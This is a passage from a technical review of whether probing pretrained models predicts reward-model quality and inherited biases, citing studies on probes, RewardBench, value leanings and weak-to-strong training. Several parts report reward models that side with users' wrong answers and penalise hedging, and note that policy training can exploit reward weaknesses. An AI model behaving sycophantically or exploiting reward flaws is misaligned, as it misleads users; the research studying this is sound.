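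Liu and colleagues then trained new models on continuous coordinates. A probe recovered the force with an $R^2$ of 0.999 from a model given only the last two positions, and about 0.9 from one given a hundred, which leaves about 100 times as much variance unexplained. A probe for the shape of the orbit scored 0.998 on the model with the long history and about 0.9 on the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model with the long history extends an ellipse, as Kepler would have done, while the other computes forces. If they are right, a force score of 0.9 would be a false pass, because the model with that score doesn't use the force to make its predictions. But their conclusion rests on probes, without interventions like those on OthelloGPT.

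*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) shows that models with nearly identical probe scores can perform very differently when planning actions in a simulated task called PushT. Linear probes recover the state from four versions with an $R^2$ of 0.89 or 0.90, yet these versions succeed in 49, 64, 71 and 93 percent of attempts. A fifth version has an $R^2$ far below zero and succeeds in 2 percent, so the probe scores help identify the broken model but not choose among the other four.

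### Encoded but not used

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense carried no information about the answer. A probe for tense was still 82.8 percent accurate on one of these networks, compared with 82.9 percent on the same kind of network trained on sentences of both tenses.

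Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the scores fell to about 63 percent but were still nearly the same whether or not tense varied in training. In an artificial task with strings of letters, networks even encoded whether a string contained a letter that the researchers had inserted at random.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a feature by deleting it. They train a linear probe with weights $\theta$ and remove its direction from every representation:

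$$h' = h - \frac{\theta \cdot h}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta .$$

They then train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until a probe does no better than guessing the most common label. If this hurts the model's predictions much more than removing the same number of random directions, the model was probably using the feature. The table shows three of the six properties they tested in BERT, which predicted about 94 percent of words correctly before they removed any directions.

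| Property | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Words correct after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe easily finds where phrases start, but deleting this information does not hurt BERT's word prediction when BERT can see the word it is predicting. Across the six properties tested in this setting, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, though six is a small number. The result also depends on the task. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, deleting the starts or ends of phrases lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

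Elazar and colleagues argue that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information. The Othello results show why this doesn't hold for linear probes, because later layers can combine signals in ways that a linear probe can't.

A model can also rely less on a rival feature while encoding it more clearly. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied the shortcut that led BERT to treat sentences with the same words as implying each other. On examples designed to defeat this shortcut, BERT scored 39 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 75 percent after fine-tuning with the best debiasing method. But a probe could also extract the shortcut more easily from the debiased model, compressing the overlap labels by a factor of 4.8, compared with 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.9 before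 any fine-tuning.

In six of the seven combinations of dataset and shortcut tested, the debiasing methods that worked better also tended to make the shortcut easier to read, plausibly because a model has to recognize a shortcut to discount it. The increase from 1.9 to 3.2 matters more for an advance check, because it shows that ordinary fine-tuning can make a rival much easier to read. A comparison of target and rival in the base model may therefore be out of date soon after training begins.

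One defense of probing is that most of these experiments test whether a network uses a feature for its current task, whereas an advance check tests what later training could use. Ravichander and colleagues recommend probes for finding what information a representation offers a later task. It doesn't matter whether BERT needs phrase boundaries to predict words if a new head could learn to use them. Mehri and Schütze's relabeling experiments support this defense, since the relations that were easy to read beforehand generalized much better. The defense is weaker when every candidate model scores well, as the four planning models did.

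### When fine-tuning distorts good features

Reshaping let Yang and Park's models fit a task despite poor representations, but training can also spoil a feature that the base model represents in exactly the right form. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, trace the problem to the new head, which starts with random weights. While the head is still learning, its errors also change the layers below it in ways that fit only the kinds of input in the training data.

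Suppose, for example, that the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$. The pretrained network computes $h = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so $h$ already equals the correct output, and the head multiplies $h$ by $v$. In every training example, $x_2$ is 0. A linear probe keeps $b_1$ and $b_2$ fixed, learns $v = 1$, and is right on all inputs.

Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes $v$ and $b_1$ together, but $b_2$ gets no gradient. If the steps are very small, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of −1, and training stops when $vb_1 = 1$. Together, these conditions give $b_1 \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx 0.79$. The model fits every training example, but for $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ it outputs 0.79 instead of 1. A lower learning rate wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes very small steps. So even light reward training could distort a good feature.

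Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. On images like the training data, fine-tuning averaged 85.1 percent accuracy and a linear probe averaged 82.9. Across ten tests on different kinds of images, the probe did better, averaging 66.2 percent compared with 59.3 for fine-tuning. Stopping the fine-tuning early didn't close this gap. Training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole network did best on both kinds of test, averaging 85.7 and 68.9 percent. The probe's advantage requires good pretrained features and test images that differ a lot from the training images. With a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning was better on the unfamiliar images too, scoring 71 percent on one dataset compared with the probe's 66.

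Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, provide direct evidence on rewards. They started from Gemma 2B, a post-trained model, and kept its original text-generating layer alongside the new reward head. They then trained both together with the loss

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ rewards the model for giving high probability to the preferred replies and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The table shows accuracy after training on 400,000 preference pairs. The last two columns are for datasets with different kinds of prompts and replies.

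| Reward model | Held-out pairs (%) | HHH-Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen base, nonlinear head | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary reward training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Reward and text losses | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The text loss helps most on HHH-Alignment, which is what we would expect if it protects useful features. But it also gives the model a second way to learn from the preferred replies, so some of the gain may come from that instead.

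The frozen model does worst on every test set, unlike the frozen models in most of Kumar and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar images. Its gap with ordinary training shrinks on unfamiliar data, from 8.3 points on held-out pairs to 7.0 on HHH-Alignment and 1.7 on MT-Bench, so some of what ordinary training adds seems not to carry over to new kinds of replies. But most of the gap remains on HHH-Alignment, so a good reward model for these preferences needs more than a new head on the base model's existing features.

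## Do probe scores predict how well a reward is learned?

In video games, an agent tends to learn the game better when a linear probe can easily read the reward from the pretrained network it is built on. For language models, some researchers have compared base models by the reward models they produce, and others have probed finished reward models. But no published study seems to have probed base models for named variables, such as honesty or harmlessness, and then checked whether the scores predict how good the resulting reward models are.

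### Reward probes in Atari games

In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) wanted a low-compute way to compare methods of pretraining an encoder, the part of a game-playing agent that turns the screen into a representation. They pretrained encoders on recorded play without using the game's rewards. They then froze each encoder and trained a probe, a logistic regression that predicts whether a given state brings a reward, on 80,000 frames and tested it on 20,000. The probe's score is its F1, which penalizes both missed rewards and false alarms, averaged over nine Atari games.

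To test whether this score predicts how well agents learn, they trained agents by reinforcement learning on top of the frozen encoders, using ten random seeds per game for each of nine pretraining setups. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps, equivalent to about two hours of human play. The table orders the setups by probe score. A game score of 0 means random play and 1 means human level.

| | | | | | | | | | |
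|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward probe (F1, %) | 52.7 | 56.2 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 67.7 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Later game score | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.96 |

The rank correlation (Spearman's) is 0.93. The probe predicts the order of the game scores much better than the size of the differences between them. For example, the encoders with probe scores of 67.4 and 67.7 later got game scores of 0.50 and 0.83. A second probe, which predicts an expert player's next action, had a weaker correlation with the same game scores. The paper reports this correlation as 0.39, but the values in its published table give 0.53.

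A probe takes 10 minutes and one reinforcement learning run takes 8 to 12 hours, so a probe is about 60 times faster. The paper's figure of up to 600 times presumably counts all ten seeds, which are needed because results vary so much between runs.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, later used the same two probes on 26 Atari games. Their published scores for eleven pretraining methods give a rank correlation of 0.95 between the reward probe and the game score, so the earlier result, from nine games, was probably not a fluke. The correlation for the action probe is 0.89. Both figures depend on how the game scores are averaged. The method from the 2022 paper ranks seventh of eleven on the reward probe and seventh on the usual game score, which leaves out extreme results. But it ranks first on the plain mean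 because of a few games such as Up'n Down, where it scored 6.7 times the human level.

These correlations are for frozen encoders, which are the easiest case for a probe because the agent uses exactly the representation that was probed. When Lee and colleagues let the encoder change during reinforcement learning, their own method's game score fell from 0.45 to 0.37, but it rose to 0.60 when they also reset the policy's layers periodically. The best result therefore came from training that changes the representation after it is probed, as most reward-model training does.

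The game also supplies the reward, so the agent never has to infer it from people's choices. Because the probe scores are averages over games, a developer can use them to help choose an encoder but not to determine which rewards that encoder will support.

Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues name two limits of the reward probe. It needs examples with known rewards, which should preferably not be too rare. It is also not very informative when the reward is too easy to predict. If states with rewards look completely different from states without them, a linear probe can separate the two even with an untrained encoder, and differences between encoders' scores are noise. Many variables in language are this easy to predict. For example, a probe for hedging words would score close to 100 percent on every candidate base model, so it couldn't help to choose among them. A probe for $w$, whether a reply's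 confidence fits its answer, leaves more room for the models' scores to differ.

### Robots

Robot control offers a test on larger and newer models. Developers often take a vision-language model, which processes images and text, and fine-tune it to imitate recorded movements. Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, examined eight such models before any robot training. They asked whether scenes that a model represents as similar also call for similar movements. For each of $N$ recorded scenes, let $A_i$ be the $k$ scenes closest to it in the model's representation, and $B_i$ the $k$ scenes with the most similar arm movements. The basic score is the average overlap,

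$$\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |A_i \cap B_i| ,$$

and the reported results use a refined version of it with $k = 10$.

The score correlated at 0.68 with the success of the robot policies later built on these models. Scores on ordinary questions about images correlated at −0.15, so measuring general ability was no substitute for checking the variable the task depends on. But with only eight models, an approximate 95 percent interval for the 0.68 correlation runs from −0.05 to 0.94.

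Xie and colleagues also report a positive correlation for frozen vision encoders, including when robots learned from an image-based reward. They note that in an earlier study of 14 such encoders, the link between an encoder's score and later success changed with the policy learning method. A check that works for one training method may therefore fail for another.

In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) probe for whether an attempt will succeed, which is closer to a reward. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a robot policy of the kind just described.) In a successful attempt of $T$ steps, the label at step $t$ is $0.99^{\,T-1-t}$, so it rises to 1 at the end; in a failed attempt it is always 0. The policies had learned only to imitate actions and had never received these labels.

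A linear probe on the policy Pi0.5 explained 74 percent of the variance in these labels on new attempts at familiar tasks, and 55 percent on tasks left out of the probe's training. Random projections, which involve no pretraining, explained 56 and 39 percent, so the pretrained features added only 18 and 16 percentage points.

A stricter test compared states from the same task at the same time step, so the probe could not succeed by detecting easy tasks or elapsed time. The probe ranked the more promising state higher in 94 percent of pairs. The control shuffled the labels, which brings any probe down to about 50 percent. The random projections would have been a more informative control.

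Two other results matter more for rewards. On a different benchmark, RobotWin, the probe explained 87 percent of the variance on familiar tasks, but on new tasks it did much worse than always guessing the average. When the researchers kept the image fixed and swapped the robot's instruction for another, the original instruction got the higher score in only 54 percent of pairs. The score mostly reflected the scene, but a reward has to depend on what the user asked for.

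The probe may still be useful for choosing moves. On the task of pushing a plate, the policy normally succeeded in 26.7 percent of attempts. Choosing at random among 16 candidate moves at each decision raised this to 33.7 percent, and choosing with the probe's help raised it to 44.3 percent. But unlike random choice, this last method also tried each candidate in a simulator and used the simulator's reward, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the probe. The success rate improved by a similar margin over random choice on a second task and barely changed on a third.

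*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) probes Pi0.5 before and after reinforcement learning and finds single internal directions that predict an attempt's outcome with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. Predicting an attempt's outcome is different from predicting how much a policy will improve when trained on a reward.

### Which base models make good reward models?

For language, Ahrabian and colleagues have the largest set of results, but their predictors are benchmark scores rather than probe scores. They trained their forty reward models, all from chat models, on the same small preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 pairs of replies divided into chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The experiments took about 4,500 GPU hours. Replacing the usual starting model, a Llama 3 model, with the best model of similar size improved results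 by 3 to 14 percent.

They compared these results with 33 common benchmarks, the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Several benchmarks correlated with reward-model accuracy at 0.8 or more. The highest correlation was with ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, using examples written to fool language models. Nothing predicted accuracy on the easier chat pairs well, because nearly every reward model scored between 90 and 95 percent on them.

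A developer needs to identify the best few models, though, and even ANLI scores did this poorly. Ahrabian and colleagues measured how many of a benchmark's top $k$ models are also among the top $k$ as reward models, and found little overlap when $k$ was small. This can happen even when the correlation is high, because the forty models range from 0.5 to 10 billion parameters and much of the correlation can come from the difference between weak and strong models. By the formula given earlier for a narrower range, a correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.41 among models whose benchmark scores are only a third as spread out.

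Combining a few predictors worked better. A regression that could drop useless predictors kept five: two coding benchmarks, a test for toxic language, a test of following instructions, and the number of parameters. On average, its predicted top five to ten models overlapped with the actual top models 18 percent more than the best single benchmark's predictions did. But the researchers fitted the final regression to all forty models and seem to have measured the overlap on the same forty, so the gain on new models would probably be smaller. Adding estimates of each model's pretraining data cut the average error from 3.2 to 1.7 percent. Those estimates covered only some of the models, so overfitting is a concern there too.

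The chosen predictors closely match what RewardBench tests, because most of its reasoning pairs are about code and one of its four categories is safety. This suggests that a reward model is good at judging what its base model is good at doing. Qwen models, for example, are strong at math. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to that benchmark, found that reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judged math better than ones built on Llama-based models ten times the size.

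However, benchmark scores and probe scores can disagree. In Mehri and Schütze's relabeling experiments, a linear probe predicted generalization better than the model's ability to recall a fact did. Probes might therefore predict reward-model quality better than benchmarks do, but Ahrabian and colleagues' results can't show whether this is true.

They also compared starting points from different stages of training, all based on Llama 3.1 8B. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage.

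| Starting point | Harder chat (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3 after training on example replies | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Meta's own chat version | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |

Training on example replies brought most of the improvement, and some of it was lost in the later stages. The evidence for this loss comes from one family of checkpoints. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that aligning a model with human preferences slightly damages its other abilities.

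The first finding is harder to reconcile with the probes of overall preference. Galatolo and Beloucif found that such probes were about as accurate on pretrained models as on preference-tuned versions, yet here a reward model that starts from the purely pretrained model is 11 points worse than the best alternative. The models and test pairs differ, and the small training set probably makes the starting point matter more. But a probe for overall preference may also miss what the harder chat and safety pairs require, which would be a reason to probe for each variable separately.

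### Probes on finished reward models

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) do probe for named variables, but in reward models that are already trained. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers six properties of a reply: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each property, they freeze the reward model and train a linear classifier on its last-token representation, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labeled replies. The benchmark has an easier version with two labels per property and a harder version with three.

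To link these scores to behavior, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For every property, the correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate against the model it started from was above 0.8.

The ten reward models came from two starting models, each trained on 50,000, 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 or 400,000 preference pairs. More data could improve both the probe scores and the policies, which would produce a high correlation even if the probe scores added no information beyond the size of the dataset. To be useful before training, a probe has to distinguish between starting models that will receive the same data, but this experiment mainly varies the amount of data.

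Some of the benchmark's scores also look uninformative. Five published reward models score exactly 90.9 percent on complexity in the two-label version, and two score exactly 54.5 percent on harmlessness. We would expect identical scores if the classifiers had learned to give the more common label every time. The results also can't be used to compare models before and after reward training, because the paper describes its baselines as reward models trained on preference data, even though they carry the names of ordinary chat models.

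Huo and colleagues also used the representations during policy training. They grouped labeled replies into clusters for each property and ignored the reward for any new reply that lay far from all the clusters. The resulting policy won 62.5 percent of comparisons, against 57.3 percent for ordinary training and 54.3 percent when they discarded the same number of replies at random. These win rates come from a single training seed, but if the result holds up, a representation can help identify untrustworthy rewards even if it can't predict how good the reward model will be.

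### From an accurate reward model to a good policy

A probe that perfectly predicted reward-model accuracy would still be only as useful as accuracy itself. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how useful accuracy is with nine popular reward models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers used each reward model to build a separate training set, with the reply it scored highest as the preferred one and another of the 16 as the rejected one. They then trained a copy of Llama on each set with DPO and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between replies from two anonymous models.

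After 12,190 votes, the best copy had a score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the unmodified Llama. Four of the nine copies scored below the unmodified model, but the differences were within the margin of error. One of those four learned from the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

Accuracy on human-labeled pairs predicted these scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was slightly higher, up to 0.80, for accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories, plausibly because training can exploit a weakness in any area. How well a reward model ranked 20 chat models overall barely predicted the scores. With only nine reward models, an approximate 95 percent interval for the 0.77 runs from 0.22 to 0.95. The true value is probably below 0.77, since Frick and colleagues compared many measures and this was the best.

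Across nine strong reward models, RewardBench accuracy correlated negatively with the Arena scores. These models cover a narrow range, so the result doesn't make the benchmark useless. It does affect how to read the results on base models, because Ahrabian and colleagues' predictors forecast RewardBench accuracy, and among the best reward models higher accuracy may not mean a better policy.

Malik and colleagues found that the value of a reward model's accuracy depends on how a developer uses the model. When 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 replies, their accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen replies. When 17 reward models were each used to train a policy with PPO, differences in accuracy mattered only among the least accurate ones. The policy scored 54.1 on a set of nine tasks before training, and about 60 after training with reward models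 whose accuracies ranged from 49.8 to 68.5 percent.

Whether the reward model and the policy came from the same line of models mattered more. Reward models built on Llama's chat version often did little to help a policy from the Tulu line, even when they were among the most accurate, although both lines descend from the same pretrained model. Training the reward model and the policy on mismatched prompts also did harm. A probe of the base model alone can't detect either problem, and it may also miss values that the reward model inherits from its base model and passes on.

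Each step from probe score to reward model to policy weakens the prediction. Suppose a probe score correlates at 0.7 with reward-model accuracy, accuracy correlates at 0.77 with policy quality, and the probe score is related to policy quality only through accuracy. The probe score's correlation with policy quality is then $0.7 \times 0.77 \approx 0.54$, which leaves about 70 percent of the variance in policy quality unexplained.

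### Half of the missing experiment exists

The forty reward models that Ahrabian and colleagues trained would be a good basis for the missing test. Someone could probe the model each was trained from for correctness, harmfulness, warranted doubt and a few rival features, then check whether the probe scores predict the reward model's accuracy on pairs where the preferred response depends on each variable.

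Probe scores would have to add predictive power beyond model size and ANLI scores, which are easy to look up. The test should also hold out whole model families, because models in a family share training data and a regression can fit family membership instead. Forty models would give a usable but rough answer. An observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95 percent interval of about 0.22 to 0.70, and the interval would be wider if related models count for less than independent ones. A smaller set of policies, each from the same model line as its reward model, could then show whether probe scores also predict how well a policy learns the reward.

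## Can a reward model's biases and failures be foreseen from its base model?

Benchmark scores give some idea of how accurate a reward model will be, but two equally accurate reward models can have different biases. A developer may want to know in advance which biases a reward model will inherit from its base model, and how well it will handle preferences unlike those in its training data. The base model's next-token probabilities can reveal some of these biases. The studies of unfamiliar preferences examined the internals of reward models only after training, so they are more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

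### Freedom or love

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) follows up an odd result from earlier work by several of the same researchers. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama, trained by the same developer on the same preferences, favored variants of "Freedom". Across the ten models, the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how their token rankings differed.

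They measured the difference with a dictionary in which psychologists have sorted words into agency (words about a person's own goals, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (words about relationships, such as "family" and "friends"). Ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, scored nouns from this dictionary as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

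When the question was about the best thing, the Llama group ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group did, and communion words lower. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Both groups still scored communion words highly. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma group, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama group.

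The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. A reward model that simply gave high scores to common words, or to the word "love" in any context, would instead have ranked the same words highly for both questions. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. Words about care reversed in the same way, but words about authority, loyalty and sanctity did not, so the differences in those three categories may have more to do with the words than with values.

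Comparing the ten models does not isolate the effect of the base model. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion, and a few developers made most of the ten. Christian and colleagues therefore also looked at the base models directly and trained reward models of their own.

### A reward hidden between two language models

They first looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 of the nouns as the next word after each question. The same split, with the same reversal, appeared in both the post-trained and the purely pretrained versions, so the leaning was visible before any preference training.

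The difference between two language models can also be written as a reward. Solving the earlier formula for policy training, $\pi_{\text{new}} \propto \pi_{\text{old}} \cdot e^{r/\beta}$, for $r$ gives, for any two models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$,

$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, and $c(x)$ a term that is the same for every reply to that prompt. This implicit reward is the one that would turn the first model into the second.

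Used directly, the formula picks out junk. Suppose the first model gives a token a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the second gives it $10^{-9}$. The log ratio is 6.9, ten times that of a word whose probability rises from 20 to 40 percent, although neither model would ever write the token. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the ratio by the average probability. With $p$ and $q$ for the token's probability under the first and second model, the score is

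$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

The word that rises from 20 to 40 percent now scores 0.21, and the junk token scores about 0.000000003. To test the score, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer such questions with ten words like "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared this version with the original, all ten words ranked at the top, as long as the prompt had the same format as in training.

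For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens in the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" scored second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The method has trouble with words that a tokenizer splits. For example, the fragments "Har" and "Un" also scored higher for Llama, and they may begin "harmony" and "unity", which are both communion words.

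This check can be run in advance and needs no labels, because one pass through each model gives the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. However, it uses the models' outputs rather than their representations. An ordinary reward model discards the layer that produced those outputs, so the leaning must reach the reward through the representations below that layer, and Christian and colleagues leave open how. A probe for whether a word concerns relationships probably wouldn't have predicted the result, since both base models surely encode the distinction but differ in which side they favor. One could test whether the representations carry this leaning by fitting a linear reward to a frozen base model and having it score the same words.

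### How much data washes it out

In their own training runs, Christian and colleagues started from the post-trained versions of the same two small models and kept the preference data and all settings identical for both. Some runs used about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, and others used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

On Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first saved checkpoint, narrowed for about a third of the training, and then stayed roughly constant. Agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma model's ranking, while "marriages" and "families" rose in the Llama model's. The source of the data made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to counteract the difference between Llama and Gemma.

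That figure doesn't carry over to other base models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned toward communion even more than the Gemma one. Its gap with Llama did not narrow on Skywork, and it remained after 106,000 pairs. The figure is also rough because the training curves follow a single question and each combination of base model and data seems to have been run only once.

Preference data probably leave the base model's leaning in place because few pairs bear on whether freedom is better than love. If so, a developer should expect a reward model to inherit leanings mainly on open questions of value, and could reduce them with a modest number of pairs about the values in question rather than 100,000 general ones. Nobody has tested this in these models.

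Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, report a similar pattern in models that write replies. They took a cognitive-science model of polite speech, which weighs a speaker's competing goals, and fitted it to open language models during post-training. The language models' values shifted most at the start of post-training, and the base model and its pretraining data had more lasting effects than the feedback dataset or the training method. Because the study didn't test reward models, it supports the general idea that models inherit values from their base model, but not the specific leanings of reward models.

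A developer can use the probability check to predict which of two base models will produce a reward model that favors, say, agency more. The check can't predict how large the difference will be after training, and Christian and colleagues didn't train policies to see whether it matters to users. It may matter little for ordinary replies. Fein and colleagues compared the scores of five reward models with how probable each reply was under one language model relative to others, which is close to an implicit reward for whole replies. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, though they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

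### Biases that depend on the training

Fein and colleagues' five reward models also allow a rough comparison of how much the base model and later training each contribute to a bias. Two of the models were built from different base models with the same developer's training pipeline, and two were built from the same base model with different pipelines.

| Reward model | Base model | Sides with a user's wrong answer (%) | Calibration |
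|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 0.35 |
| Skywork | Qwen3 8B | 24 | 0.18 |
| AllenAI | Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 0.27 |

The third column covers only questions that the reward model answers correctly when the user suggests nothing. Calibration is the correlation between the stated confidence level a reward model prefers and whether it chooses the right answer.

Changing the pipeline shifted the sycophancy rate by 27 points, while changing the base model shifted it by 7. For calibration, the base model made the larger difference. Each comparison uses a single pair of models, and the sets of questions differ slightly, so the results only suggest that some biases depend on the base model more than others do. But no check on Llama 3.1 8B alone could have predicted the sycophancy rate, because two reward models built on it have rates that differ by almost a factor of two.

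A bias against hedging, by contrast, appeared regardless of the base model. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged, the opposite of what the reward for warranted doubt requires. Hedging a correct answer reduced their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6 percent on average. A developer could have forecast this failure from the record of other reward models, without examining the base model.

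Fein and colleagues then removed the hedging direction, which is the average difference between the representations of hedged and unhedged answers, from the layer that the reward head reads. Afterwards, every model preferred the plain answer on questions it had ranked correctly and the hedged answer on questions it had got wrong. So the finished models contained something like $w$, but a general penalty for hedging masked it. Fein and colleagues did not probe the base models. If $w$ was readable there too, a check of the base model would have found it, but the reward would still have failed until someone removed the penalty.

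### A weak teacher and a strong student

Reward models can also fail because their labels are wrong in ways the base model could have corrected. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. They hoped the large model would outperform the small one because a strong pretrained model should already represent the task well, so the small model would only have to "elicit what the strong model already knows". Checking a base model in advance for signs of a reward model's failures relies on the same assumption about pretrained representations.

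They measured success by the share of the gap that the student closes:

$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 80 and the student scores 70, the student has closed half the gap.

The large models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment, the largest students often closed more than half the gap. On the data that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models, students usually closed only about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy on the reward data rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as the student learned the teacher's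 mistakes.

Burns and colleagues improved the reward students by first training them to continue the conversations in the dataset, without the preference labels. This closed another 10 to 20 percent of the gap. They had expected this training to make the relevant features more prominent, but they did not probe for them, so we don't know whether that is why it worked. They list the difference between the language tasks and the reward data as an open question.

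They did measure linear readability on some of the language tasks, which is evidence about fine-tuning in general. A linear probe trained on correct labels averaged 72 percent accuracy on the untouched large model, compared with 82 percent for fine-tuning on the same labels. After they fine-tuned the model on the weak teacher's labels, a new probe trained on correct labels scored 78 percent, noticeably better than the fine-tuned model's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the right answer easier to read from the model, even though its answers didn't fully reflect it.

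A reward model may still learn a feature that has a low probe score before training, because training on even poor labels can make that feature easier to decode. Fine-tuning had the same effect on the rival feature in Mendelson and Belinkov's study.

EleutherAI, a research group, found that in open models, a probe fitted to the frozen student with the teacher's labels usually doesn't work as a substitute for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B beat its much smaller teacher on all 21 language tasks where there was room to improve. Probes on the pretrained model's middle layer did worse than fine-tuning on most of these tasks, though better on a few.

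Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may be too easy. Their large student models copied fewer of the teacher's errors than small ones did, but the teacher was a small language model. Students may copy a human teacher's errors more readily, because pretraining teaches them to imitate people, not small language models.

### When the preferences change

A weak teacher becomes less reliable when it labels unfamiliar data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained teachers on ordinary photographs and had them label distorted ones. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the student trained on those labels did worse than its teacher. In that study the data shifted before the student was trained, but with reward models another shift comes after training, when they score replies unlike those they were trained on.

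In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the later shift on reward models. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, training on one dataset and testing on all three of the same type. The teachers had 1 to 2 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion. All started from post-trained Llama or Qwen models.

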